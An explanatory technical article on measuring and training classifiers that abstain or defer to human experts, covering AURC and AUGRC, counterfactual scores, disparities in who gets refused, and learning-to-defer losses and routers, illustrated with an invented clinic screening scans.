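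The uneven weights can make a worse classifier look better. Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with 20 invented predictions, but ten are enough:

| Classifier | Places of the errors | Accuracy | Right–wrong pairs in the correct order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 10 | 80% | 50% | 30.3% | 11% |
| Y | 5 and 6 | 80% | 50% | 14.9% | 11% |
| Z | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 43% | 25.9% | 18% |

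X and Y are equally accurate and rank their errors equally well, but X's AURC is twice Y's. Z makes more errors than X and ranks them less well, but its AURC is still lower (better) because X's most confident answer is wrong.

The same thing happened with real photographs from CIFAR-10. Traub and colleagues compared the confidence score that a Deep Gamblers network learns with a score based on Monte Carlo dropout. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and its score ranked errors better, but its AURC was worse. Four of its 446 errors produced the peaks in its selective risk up to about 27% coverage. Both methods made their most confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly have measured labelling mistakes.

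Someone who plans to answer only the safest few cases has good reason to care about the most confident errors. But they can report selective risk at the planned coverage, without averaging over coverages they will never use.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image collections to find out how often the choice of measure matters. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six collections. The rankings by each measure were stable across 500 random resamples of the test images, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Some of the changes are small in practice, though. On one collection, dropout entropy fell from fourth place to ninth, but six of the 13 scores had almost the same AUGRC there, and the gap between fourth and ninth place amounts to about one extra uncaught error in 10,000 cases.

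### Ranking, accuracy and probability

The fourth column of the table above shows the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. AUROC does not measure how many errors there are, so a classifier that is right 60% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is right 99% of the time.

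AUGRC combines AUROC with accuracy. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy on all cases, then for a large collection

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

To see why, draw two cases at random and use the confidence of the second as the threshold. AUGRC is the chance that the first case is wrong and still passes. The first term covers draws in which the second case is right but has lower confidence. The other term covers draws in which both are wrong, since the first will then have the higher confidence half of the time. With the clinic's accuracy of 90%, AUGRC is 5% for a random ranking, 1.4% for an AUROC of 0.9 and 0.5% for a perfect ranking. (With only ten cases the values come out slightly higher, because each case also passes its own threshold.)

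The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the clinic's classifier is right on nine scans in ten and gives every scan a confidence of 0.9. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If it instead gives 0.6 to every scan it gets right and 0.5 to every scan it gets wrong, its confidences rank all the right answers above the wrong ones, and the clinic could refuse exactly the 100 errors. But its Brier score is worse, at 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.169.

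The Brier score therefore mixes ranking with calibration, so a classifier can improve its score without getting better at choosing which cases to refuse. For this reason, Gogulapati reports it separately from the ranking measures. The Brier score also requires a probability, but a usable confidence score may be something else, such as a distance from the training data.

### How researchers have received AUGRC

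Only some work from 2025 and 2026 has adopted AUGRC. Zhou and colleagues mention the objection to AURC but still study it, and treat it as something a network can be trained to minimise directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still calls AURC a popular summary. Gogulapati uses it for photographs, and *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses it for cervical screening.

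Sadib and colleagues report both measures for their thyroid images, and mutual information ranked last on both. Neither area was enough to decide which score the hospital should use, because no score was best on every practical outcome, such as how many cancers the system wrongly cleared or how many images it left to the radiologist.

*One Score, Two Decisions* uses the formula above to argue that AUGRC adds nothing as a second check on AUROC when comparing two confidence scores for the same classifier. Accuracy is the same for both scores, so AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the two measures must agree. The formula matches the paper's own results to within 0.00001. AUGRC is more useful when a method, such as dropout or Deep Gamblers, changes the classifier's answers as well as its confidence.

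Other criticisms apply to any average over thresholds. The clinic needs to know what happens at 80% coverage. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a method can have a good area because it does well between 50% and 70% coverage and still be the worse choice at 80%, as happened in one of its experiments. In one comparison in *One Score, Two Decisions*, one score was better over the whole curve, but the other was better by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen working point, although that gap may have been due to chance.

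Reports of AURC also need to state the range of coverage they average over. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result about signs that a language model's reasoning has gone wrong. The original work reported AURC values for 300 problems, 63% of which the model got right, but did not give the range of coverage. A perfect ranking of those problems would score about 1% if the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, the highest coverage the original's main signal reached, and about 8% over the full range. In the original work, the main signal beat every low-compute alternative, but the reproduction did not find this with either range. The paper also warns against comparing AURC between models of different accuracy, because a less accurate model starts with more errors to rank.

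Even over the full range of coverage, the AURC can depend on how predictions are combined. The Pap smear study divided its images into five parts, trained a classifier for each, and reported that the average of the five AURC values can differ appreciably from the AURC of the pooled predictions. Each classifier's confidence was rescaled separately, so a score of 0.9 from one did not mean the same as 0.9 from another.

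These areas usually count every error as 1. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC, like any measure computed only from which ranked answers are wrong, cannot distinguish two systems whose errors are in the same places but have different losses. Suppose ten ranked scans include errors in second and ninth place, one a missed disease with a loss of 10 and the other a false alarm with a loss of 1. AURC is the same whichever comes first. Averaging the losses the way AUGRC averages errors gives 0.92 when the missed disease is in second place and 0.29 when it is in ninth. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to accept such losses, but a researcher still has to choose them.

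### The answers that nobody sees

The clinic can't tell from any of these measures how good the classifier would be on the scans it refuses, unless the clinic can look at the hidden answers. The invented clinic can, which is how it knows about the 76 errors. A customer who rents a classifier from a company may see only a blank for each refused scan.

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) defines a classifier's counterfactual score as the average score it would have had if it had not been allowed to abstain. In the paper's example, a company offers a free version of its program, which refuses some cases, and a paid version, which answers all of them. A customer wants to know how accurate the paid version is before buying it, but can test only the free one. For the clinic, the counterfactual score is 90%, while accuracy on the answered scans is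 97%.

They treat refusals as missing data, like unanswered questions in a survey. Scoring only the answered scans gives the wrong result because the classifier tends to refuse the scans it would misclassify. Correcting for this requires two assumptions.

One assumption is that scores are missing at random, meaning that once the input is known, the decision to abstain gives no further information about whether the hidden answer is right. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the test cases are independent of the training data, because the classifier has no access to a test case's label when it decides whether to answer. A hospital can ensure this independence by testing the classifier on its own patients. If the test cases come from a public collection, the classifier may have been trained on them.

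The other assumption, positivity, is that every input has some chance of getting an answer. It is harder to satisfy. A classifier with a fixed threshold violates it, because it never answers on scans below the cut-off. In the clinic, an outsider would see 776 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 200 blanks. The hidden answers could all be wrong or all be right, so the counterfactual accuracy could be anywhere from 77.6% to 97.6%, and more scans of the same kind would not narrow the range.

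Now suppose the classifier answers one in ten of the low-confidence scans, chosen at random. The outsider sees 20 of those answers, and about 12 should be right. Each answer represents ten scans, so the 12 right answers count as 120, and the estimate is 776 + 120 = 896 right answers in 1,000, close to the true 900. Choe and colleagues use an estimator that also predicts the score from the input, which makes better use of few observations.

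However, a clinic would have to release some answers that the classifier would otherwise withhold for good reason. Choe and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical uses, positivity may have to come from a policy. For instance, a regulator could require companies to show an auditor a random sample of withheld answers that no doctor acts on.

The hidden answers matter if the classifier is a backup for days when no radiologist is available. If a radiologist always reads the refused scans, the clinic has no reason to prefer a classifier that would have done well on them.

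### Giving credit for a refusal

Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2017), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, take nearly the opposite view of withheld answers. One of their measures, classification quality, counts the right answers the classifier gives and the wrong answers it withholds, so a refusal raises the score only if the withheld answer was wrong.

Under Rule A, the clinic's classifier gives 776 right answers and withholds 76 wrong ones, for a quality of 85.2%. Under Rule B, it gives 760 right answers and withholds 60 wrong ones, for a quality of 82%. If it never refused, it would score 90%. Rule A scores lower than that because it also withholds 124 right answers, and each of these counts as much as an error. Scoring by quality is the same as using Chow's rule with a refusal penalty of 0.5, so refusing a group of scans raises the score only if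 more than half of the answers would have been wrong.

*Deference-Aware Evaluation for Human-in-the-Loop AI Systems*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, gives more credit for refusals. It argues that standard measures encourage overconfidence by treating confident and uncertain wrong answers alike. It therefore counts appropriate deferral as correct and only confident wrong answers as true failures. It divides by all cases so that the result is comparable with the standard measure.

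The test task was screening for systematic reviews, in which researchers gather every study on a question and sort the relevant from the irrelevant. Six leading AI models screened 2,729 studies from five reviews. The model that came first on recall, the share of relevant studies it included, was among the weakest under the new scoring. Its recall was high because it confidently included too many studies, and it almost never deferred. The best-calibrated model came first on all the new measures at every confidence threshold tested.

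A simple test of such a scheme is to score a system that defers everything. This system makes no confident errors, so it gets a perfect score if every deferral counts as correct. Scored this way, the clinic's classifier would get 97.6% under Rule A and 96% under Rule B, which is 1 minus the generalized risk, and 100% if it deferred all 1,000 scans. If a deferral is appropriate only when the hidden answer was wrong, as in classification quality, deferring everything would score 10%. The abstract doesn't define "appropriate" or mention a system that defers everything, so it leaves this problem unresolved.

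It does propose using the gap between the new score and the standard one to indicate how many of a model's errors come with low confidence. But the gap would not reveal that a system defers everything if the standard score uses the answers the system would have given. In the clinic, such a system would have a standard score of 90% and a new score of 100%, and so would an ideal classifier that deferred exactly the 100 cases it would get wrong. The first defers 1,000 cases and the second defers 100, so a score of this kind needs to be reported with the deferral rate or include a penalty for each deferral.

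The generalized risk at a single threshold has the same weakness, since it is zero for a classifier that never answers. AUGRC avoids this by averaging over every coverage from near 0% to 100%, so a classifier cannot improve its score by refusing more.

### Who gets refused

The clinic's selective risk of 3% hides a rate of 14% among patients with dense tissue, and refusals can be just as uneven. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients have such tissue and that Rule A's refusals fall as follows:

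| Patients | Scans | Refused | Error rate with no refusals | Error rate among answered scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common tissue | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| Dense tissue | 200 | 100 (50%) | 20% | 14% |

Abstaining lowers the classifier's error rate both for patients with dense tissue and for other patients. But patients with dense tissue are four times as likely to get no answer. The answers they do get are almost ten times as likely to be wrong as other patients' answers, up from less than three times when the classifier answered every case.

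*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) reports a similar pattern in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each, a classifier could use a shortcut that works for most cases. For example, many patients with fluid around the lung have a chest tube to drain it, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose illness may not have been diagnosed or treated.

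The researchers divided each collection into groups by the right label and the presence of the shortcut, and raised the confidence threshold step by step. Average accuracy improved on all five collections. For the group with the lowest accuracy at the start, the results were much worse:

- On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs where the task is to tell hair colour and gender is the shortcut, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier refused more cases.
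- On three collections, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95% over the same range, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

To separate this effect from the fact that some groups are harder to classify, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Using Monte Carlo dropout as the confidence score gave similar results.

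Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence of an answer if it is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Refusing low-confidence cases removes the margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in one group follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier is right 84% of the time in this group, and refusing every case with a confidence below 1 raises its accuracy to 96%. In another group, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is −0.5. The classifier is right 31% of the time in this second group, and the same threshold lowers its accuracy to 18%.

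Jones and colleagues prove that a higher threshold always helps a group that starts above 50% accuracy and always hurts one that starts below it, provided the margin distribution is symmetric and meets a mild condition on its shape, which bell curves satisfy. This fits CelebA, where the worst group started below 50%. It does not explain the mixed results on the X-rays, where the worst group started above 50% but the margins were lopsided.

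They also tested a remedy: making the groups more equal before the classifier refuses anything. They trained new classifiers to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst. Raising the threshold on these classifiers consistently improved accuracy in the worst group, at about the rate of the imaginary classifier, though small gaps remained on the X-rays and on a collection of bird photographs. The method requires group labels for the training data, which many hospitals won't have.

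Jones and colleagues looked at accuracy and left unequal refusal rates for later work. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) derives the most accurate classifier that stays within set limits on both unfairness and abstention. The method adjusts an existing classifier's output using only unlabelled cases. With enough of these, it meets the limits however poor the original classifier is, although its accuracy still depends on that classifier. In their experiments, a moderate rate of abstention removed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The method makes some decisions partly at random, as Choe and colleagues note, so two patients with identical scans may get different treatment.

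More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models tend to be less certain about groups that are rare in their training data, so withholding uncertain predictions can widen existing disparities. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that methods for fair abstention usually check only a few broad groups. A classifier might refuse men and women equally often and still refuse most older women with dense tissue. For very small subgroups, the paper proposes using evidence from the larger groups they belong to, so that scarce data does not automatically leave these patients without an answer.

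## How does a system learn to hand cases to another decision maker?

Rule B produces fewer errors than Rule A once we count the radiologist's 200 readings. Under Rule A, the classifier makes 24 errors and the radiologist makes 50, for a total of 74. Under Rule B, the classifier makes 40 and the radiologist makes 20, for a total of 60. System accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier or the radiologist decides correctly, is 92.6% under Rule A and 94% under Rule B. To find a rule like B, a system has to learn about the radiologist as well as the scans.

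### The system loss and its best rule

The paper that introduced learning to defer, *Predict Responsibly* by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), which a conference published in 2018, scores the model and the expert together. Let *h*(*x*) be the model's answer on case *x*, *m* the expert's answer and *y* the right label. A router *r* decides who answers, with *r*(*x*) = 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the model keeps it. Let *c* be the fee for using the expert, measured in errors. The system loss is the average over all cases of

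(1 − *r*(*x*)) · [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) · ([*m* ≠ *y*] + *c*),

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. A case that the model keeps has a loss of 1 if the model is wrong. A deferred case has a loss of *c* if the expert is right and 1 + *c* if the expert is wrong. (Madras and colleagues trained with a loss based on the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, but most later papers count errors.)

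Over the clinic's 1,000 scans, the total loss is 100 without deferral, 74 + 200*c* under Rule A and 60 + 200*c* under Rule B. Rule A therefore reduces the total loss if the fee *c* is below 0.13 errors per scan, and Rule B does if it is below 0.2.

The best possible rule comes from comparing two expected losses on a single case. Let *p* be the highest class probability and *e* the expert's chance of being right on cases with these features. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − *e* + *c*. Deferring is better when 1 − *e* + *c* < 1 − *p*, or

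*e* − *c* > *p*.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved this for a fee of zero.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is equally good at everything. If *e* is 0.85 on every scan and the fee is 0.05, deferring always has an expected loss of 0.2, so the clinic should defer whenever *p* is below 0.8. Now suppose that the fee stays at 0.05 but the radiologist's skill varies:

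| Scan | Model's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance | Fixed refusal cost of 0.2 | Best rule for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow in dense tissue | 0.55 | 0.50 | Refuse | Keep, as 0.45 < 0.55 |
| Clear picture, patient with a recent blood test | 0.90 | 0.99 | Answer | Defer, as 0.94 > 0.90 |

With a fixed penalty for deferring, the clinic sends the radiologist the scan they would read no better than chance and keeps the one they would almost certainly get right. Madras and colleagues give a similar example, where a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse. They add that a model should also defer fewer cases from a group the doctor is biased against.

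If *p* is the true probability, an expert can be right more often than *p* only by using information that the model lacks, such as the blood test. If the radiologist saw only the same picture as the model, the best rule would never defer. Real models only approximate the true probabilities, though, so an expert with the same picture can still help.

Madras and colleagues tested their method on criminal records, using it to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They simulated the expert with a second program that had extra information about violent reoffending, then flipped 30% of its predictions for people below the average age. This made the simulated expert less accurate overall than the model. Systems that learned to defer sent the expert more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones than systems with a fixed penalty for refusing. The best of the systems that learned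 to defer were more accurate than either the model or the simulated expert alone.

### Why training needs a substitute

To train a neural network, a program repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss counts errors, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer and deferral the same. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which way to move the weights.

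Other kinds of search also face computational limits. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest setting, in which the model and the router each divide the cases with a straight line (or a flat plane, if there are many features). They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no fast algorithm can reliably find a pair with an error rate clearly below 50%, unless NP = RP. That would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe. Without deferral, a perfect line is easy to find if one exists.

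The proof uses an expert who answers "no" to everything. The system then outputs "yes" only if the model predicts "yes" and the router sends the case to the model, so the "yes" region is the overlap of two half-planes. Computer scientists already knew that such overlaps are hard to learn. For problems of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues write the task as an integer program and solve it exactly with commercial software.

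The usual solution is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimise and whose minimum should lead to the same decisions. Ordinary classifiers already use one called cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the right label. It is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. A small change in the classifier's weights always changes the loss a little.

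### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag extended cross-entropy by treating "defer" as one more label. The clinic's network would then have three outputs, "disease", "no disease" and "defer", and a softmax step would turn them into shares that add up to 1. Let *s*(*y*) be the share of the right label and *s*(defer) the share of "defer". The loss on one training case is

−ln *s*(*y*) if the expert was wrong, and −ln *s*(*y*) − ln *s*(defer) if the expert was right.

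Suppose a patient has the disease and the system assigns shares of 0.5 to "disease", 0.2 to "no disease" and 0.3 to "defer". If the radiologist missed the disease, the loss is 0.69, and training raises only the share of "disease". If the radiologist found it, the loss is 0.69 + 1.20 = 1.89, and training raises the share of "defer", mainly at the expense of "no disease". Once trained, the system picks the output with the largest share.

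An example shows why this leads to the right decisions. Suppose that many scans have the same features, and that on these scans the disease has a probability of 0.7 and the radiologist is right 90% of the time. The logarithms then have average weights of 0.7 for "disease", 0.3 for "no disease" and 0.9 for "defer", which add up to 1.9. Their weighted sum is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so the best shares are 0.7/1.9 = 37%, 0.3/1.9 = 16% and 0.9/1.9 = 47%. The system defers because 0.9 is more than 0.7, as the best rule requires when there is no fee. A fee lowers the weight of "defer".

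Mozannar and Sontag proved in this way that their loss is consistent (also called Bayes-consistent), which means that if training minimizes the surrogate loss, it also minimizes the system loss. Madras and colleagues' loss lacks this property. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted that loss to photographs from CIFAR-10, the system learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same.

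They also compared their loss with a simpler method that has the same guarantee. It trains a classifier and a second network that predicts whether the expert will be right, then lets the classifier or the expert decide, depending on which has the higher confidence score. The simulated expert was perfect on some of the ten kinds of photograph and guessed on the rest. The new loss did about one percentage point better on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five kinds, the gap was much larger (70.1% against 62.3%). They attribute this to the simpler method having to train two networks on the same small set of data.

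### Two repairs

It should also be possible to use the shares to estimate how often the expert is right. At the minimum, *s*(defer) equals *e*/(1 + *e*), so *e* equals *s*(defer)/(1 − *s*(defer)). In the example above, this is 0.474/0.526, or 0.9. But the network can produce an *s*(defer) above a half, and a share of 0.6 would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such impossible values on 39.4% of the test images in a simulation with CIFAR-10.

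Their fix replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no questions, one for each label ("is it a cat?") and one for the expert ("will the expert be right?"). Each answer is a probability between 0 and 1, and the answers don't have to add up to 1. This one-versus-all loss is also consistent. In the simulation, its calibration error for the expert's accuracy was 3.0%, against 7.6% for the softmax version with estimates above 1 cut to 1. A clinic that wants to tell patients how reliable the radiologist's reading is would need the better-calibrated version, even if both defer the same scans.

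The other repair concerns models that are too simple to fit every case. Suppose the expert is perfect on one large group of patients, and a straight line can separate ill from healthy only in the remaining group. The ideal classifier would ignore the first group and fit the second. A classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups and may fit neither well. Consistency does not prevent this, because it assumes that training can choose among all possible functions.

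Mozannar and Sontag used this example to argue for training the classifier and the router together, but in 200 trials with artificial data of this kind, their own loss did no better than the method that compares two confidences. It beat that method, by 6.4 points, only when they removed the −ln *s*(*y*) term from cases that the expert gets right, which makes the loss inconsistent. That term penalises the network for not fitting the label even on a case that it hands over. When the expert is right, the two terms also conflict, so the loss is lowest when each share is a half, and even then it is 1.39.

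Mozannar and colleagues moved the sum inside the logarithm. When the expert is right, their loss is −2 ln(*s*(*y*) + *s*(defer)), which is zero when the right label and "defer" together receive all of the share, however it is split between them. Training can therefore leave a case to the expert without a penalty. They proved that the loss is realizable-consistent, meaning that if some pair of the chosen type makes no system errors, minimising the loss over pairs of that type finds one. They could not determine whether it was also Bayes-consistent. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is and described a family of losses with both properties.

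| Loss | If the expert is right | If the expert is wrong | Bayes-consistent | Realizable-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag | −ln *s*(*y*) − ln *s*(defer) | −ln *s*(*y*) | Yes | No |
| One-versus-all | Separate losses, with "yes" as the target for the expert | Separate losses, with "no" as the target for the expert | Yes | No |
| Mozannar and colleagues | −2 ln(*s*(*y*) + *s*(defer)) | −2 ln *s*(*y*) | Yes | Yes |

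On artificial data for which a perfect pair of lines existed, the realizable-consistent loss reached 97.9% system accuracy, compared with 89.1% for the Mozannar–Sontag loss and 91.8% for one-versus-all. On real data, where no perfect pair is likely to exist, the gains were mostly about a percentage point or less. The realizable-consistent loss also has a local minimum for every way of dividing the cases between the system and the other decision maker, so training can settle in a poor one, although this did not happen on the artificial data.

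A classifier that leaves whole groups of patients to the radiologist may be useless for those patients when the radiologist is ill. Mozannar and colleagues therefore add an optional term that trains the classifier on every case. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far the classifier specialises.

### Several experts

When there are several experts, each with their own chance of being right and their own fee, the best rule is to subtract the fee from the chance and pick whoever has the highest result. Suppose the classifier has a 0.70 chance of being right on a scan, a general radiologist has a 0.80 chance at a fee of 0.02, and a chest specialist has a 0.95 chance at a fee of 0.10. After subtracting the fees, the values are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.85, so the scan should go to the specialist.

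The Mozannar–Sontag loss extends to several experts with one extra class per expert. It remains Bayes-consistent, but the differences between shares shrink as experts are added. If a label is certain and one expert is right 90% of the time, the best shares are 1/1.9 = 53% for the label and 47% for the expert. With ten such experts, they are 10% for the label and 9% for each expert, so a small error in training can change the decision.

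Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that a classifier trained to defer to several experts underfits, meaning it fails to learn even the patterns in its training data. With one expert this happens only under certain conditions, but with several it is inherent in the problem because the system must also learn which expert to trust. Their method, PiCCE, picks one confident and correct expert for each training case, so training resembles the single-expert case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) instead estimates the label probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately and compares them only at the end, so an extra expert no longer takes a share away from the labels.

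Extending the repair for simple models to several experts also took new work. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, point out that earlier losses for several experts were Bayes-consistent but not realizable-consistent, and they construct losses that are both. Their proof excludes the logarithm when there are two or more experts, because its value grows without limit as a share approaches zero. One replacement is 1 minus the share. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) calls a 2025 analysis with these properties the most general analysis of learning to defer.

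### Training the router afterwards

All of this assumes that the clinic can train the classifier. A clinic that rents one can't, and a company with a large language model may find retraining too expensive. Both can still train a router for a finished model. In their 2025 paper, Mao and colleagues treat the model as one more expert with a fixed way of answering, and train the router to choose among all the experts. On each training case, the surrogate loss weights each expert by 1 minus that expert's cost, so training raises the scores of experts who were right and cheap to consult.

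*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a loss of this kind, if no cost exceeds 1 and the surrogate loss is within *u* of its minimum, the system loss is within 2√*u* of its minimum. To guarantee a system loss within 0.02 of the minimum, training would have to bring the surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum, though the router may do better than this bound.

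Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) build the router differently in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They imagine reweighting the cases so that those the model handles well become more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the real mix of cases. In one version, a case with expected loss *L* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*L*/γ), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. They reweight the cases for the expert in the same way, and the system defers when the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's is low.

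With γ = 1, if the model's expected loss on a case is 0.3 and the expert's is 0.1, the ratio is exp(−0.2) = 0.82, apart from a constant that is the same for every case. The ratio depends only on the difference between the two expected losses, so a threshold on it again gives the best rule. Training, however, becomes the familiar task of telling two sets of cases apart. The clinic can also move the threshold later, without retraining, if the radiologist has less time. In experiments, the method was competitive with older ones and held up better when the researchers corrupted the data in various ways.

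In a cascade, the expert is a larger model. A small model answers first, the router sends the larger model the questions that the small one is likely to get wrong, and the fee is the extra computation. If the large model uses 20 times as much computation and receives 30% of the questions, the average is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per question, compared with 20 if the large model answered everything. The rule *e* − *c* > *p* still applies, but a large model is often better than a small one on nearly everything, so routing is easier than with a human specialist.

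### When is low confidence enough?

The simplest router, like Rule A, defers the cases where the model's confidence is lowest, without estimating how well the expert would do on them. This is optimal if the expert is equally likely to be right on every case, because the best rule is then a threshold on *p*. It also works if the expert finds the same cases hard but does better on them. Suppose *e* = 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so that the expert is right 75% of the time when the model has a 50% chance of being right, and 95% of the time when the model has a 90% chance. The expert's advantage, *e* − *p*, shrinks as *p* rises, so with a fee of 0.05, the best rule is to defer whenever *p* is below 0.9.

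Deferring on low confidence fails when cases with the same *p* have very different values of *e*. A confidence threshold then treats a scan that the radiologist can read the same as one that they can't. Soen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Jitkrittum and others, which found that simple scores can fail when experts are specialised or when the data change.

Mozannar and colleagues tested both situations. The table gives system accuracy for three of their methods on some of their data. ImageNet16H consists of photographs with added noise. The "comparing confidences" method trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right.

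| Data | Low confidence only | Comparing confidences | Realizable-consistent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, perfect pair of lines exists | 88.2% | 91.8% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert knows 5 of 10 classes | 74.7% | 62.1% | 79.5% |
| Hate speech, human labels | 92.6% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet16H, strongest noise, human labels | 75.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity, human labels | 89.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |

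Learned deferral clearly outperforms deferring when the model's confidence is low if the researchers gave the expert a sharp specialism. With human labels, the low-confidence rule does about as well on hate speech and noisy photographs and slightly worse on X-rays. The smallest differences mean little. ImageNet16H, the set of noisy photographs, has only about 1,200 images, and each test used a fifth of them, so one image changes the score by 0.4 points.

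Mozannar and colleagues recommend comparing confidences as the first method to try, although in their own results on CIFAR-10 it came more than 12 points behind deferring on low confidence alone. It can also make a system less fair than either the expert or the classifier alone. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on tweets with a simulated expert who was about equally accurate on every dialect. Harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged more often than other harmless tweets, by 3 points for the expert, 23 for the classifier alone and 45 for the two together.

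A clinic can check which situation it is in before training anything. It needs a few hundred past scans, each with the classifier's confidence, the radiologist's reading and the correct label. If the radiologist's accuracy on scans with similar classifier confidence varies little across types of patient and image, other rules are unlikely to do much better than Rule A.

### Learning from fewer expert answers

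Standard training requires every expert's answer on every training case. With 10 experts and 50,000 cases, that is half a million answers. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this to at most one answer per case. Their algorithm assumes that the right labels are known and keeps a set of candidate routers that are still plausible. For each case, it

1. picks one expert at random,
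2. measures how much the candidates disagree about that expert on this case,
3. asks the expert with a probability equal to that disagreement,
4. gives the answer more weight if it was unlikely to ask, which keeps the averages correct, and
5. drops candidates whose estimated loss is clearly above the best.

As the candidates converge, the algorithm asks less often. If a perfect router exists, the number of questions grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, and a refined version of the proof gives an even slower rate.

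On ten public datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert answers. Part of this saving comes from asking at most one expert per case, which alone cuts the answers to 50% with two experts and to under 4% with 26. The experts were artificial, and each was perfect on one class and guessed on all others, so their strengths were unusually easy to discover. The budget covers only training and does not limit how many cases the finished router defers.

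Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, avoid training a router. They use conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The method scores each case in a calibration set by how unlikely the model found the right label, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave that label. If the sets should contain the right label 90% of the time, the threshold is roughly the 900th lowest of 1,000 scores. The set for a new case then includes every label that scores at or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a photograph that the model considers 50% likely to be a cat, 40% a dog and 10% a deer gets the set {cat, dog}. The 90% rate is an average over all cases and holds if new cases resemble the calibration set.

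If the set contains one label, the system accepts the model's answer. If it contains several, the case goes to the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. The system calculates this record from past cases in which both the expert's answer and the right label belong to the set. If the set for a photograph contains "cat" and "dog", an expert who is right 97% of the time on those labels and 88% overall would get it ahead of one who is right 80% of the time on them and 95% overall. To add an expert, a clinic only needs a sample of that person's past answers.

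Conformal routing is training-free, but it still needs labels. It used 1,500 per expert on CIFAR10-H, a set of photographs labelled by many people, and 840 on a collection of skin images with simulated experts. The learned methods used 50,000 and 8,000. On CIFAR10-H, conformal routing was 99.2% to 99.5% accurate, slightly below the best learned method at 99.6%. But it sent only 49% to 64% of the photographs to a person, while the learned methods sent all of them. On the skin images, it was the most accurate method with two of the three networks, but it deferred 32% to 39% of cases, compared with 7% to 15% for the closest competing method.

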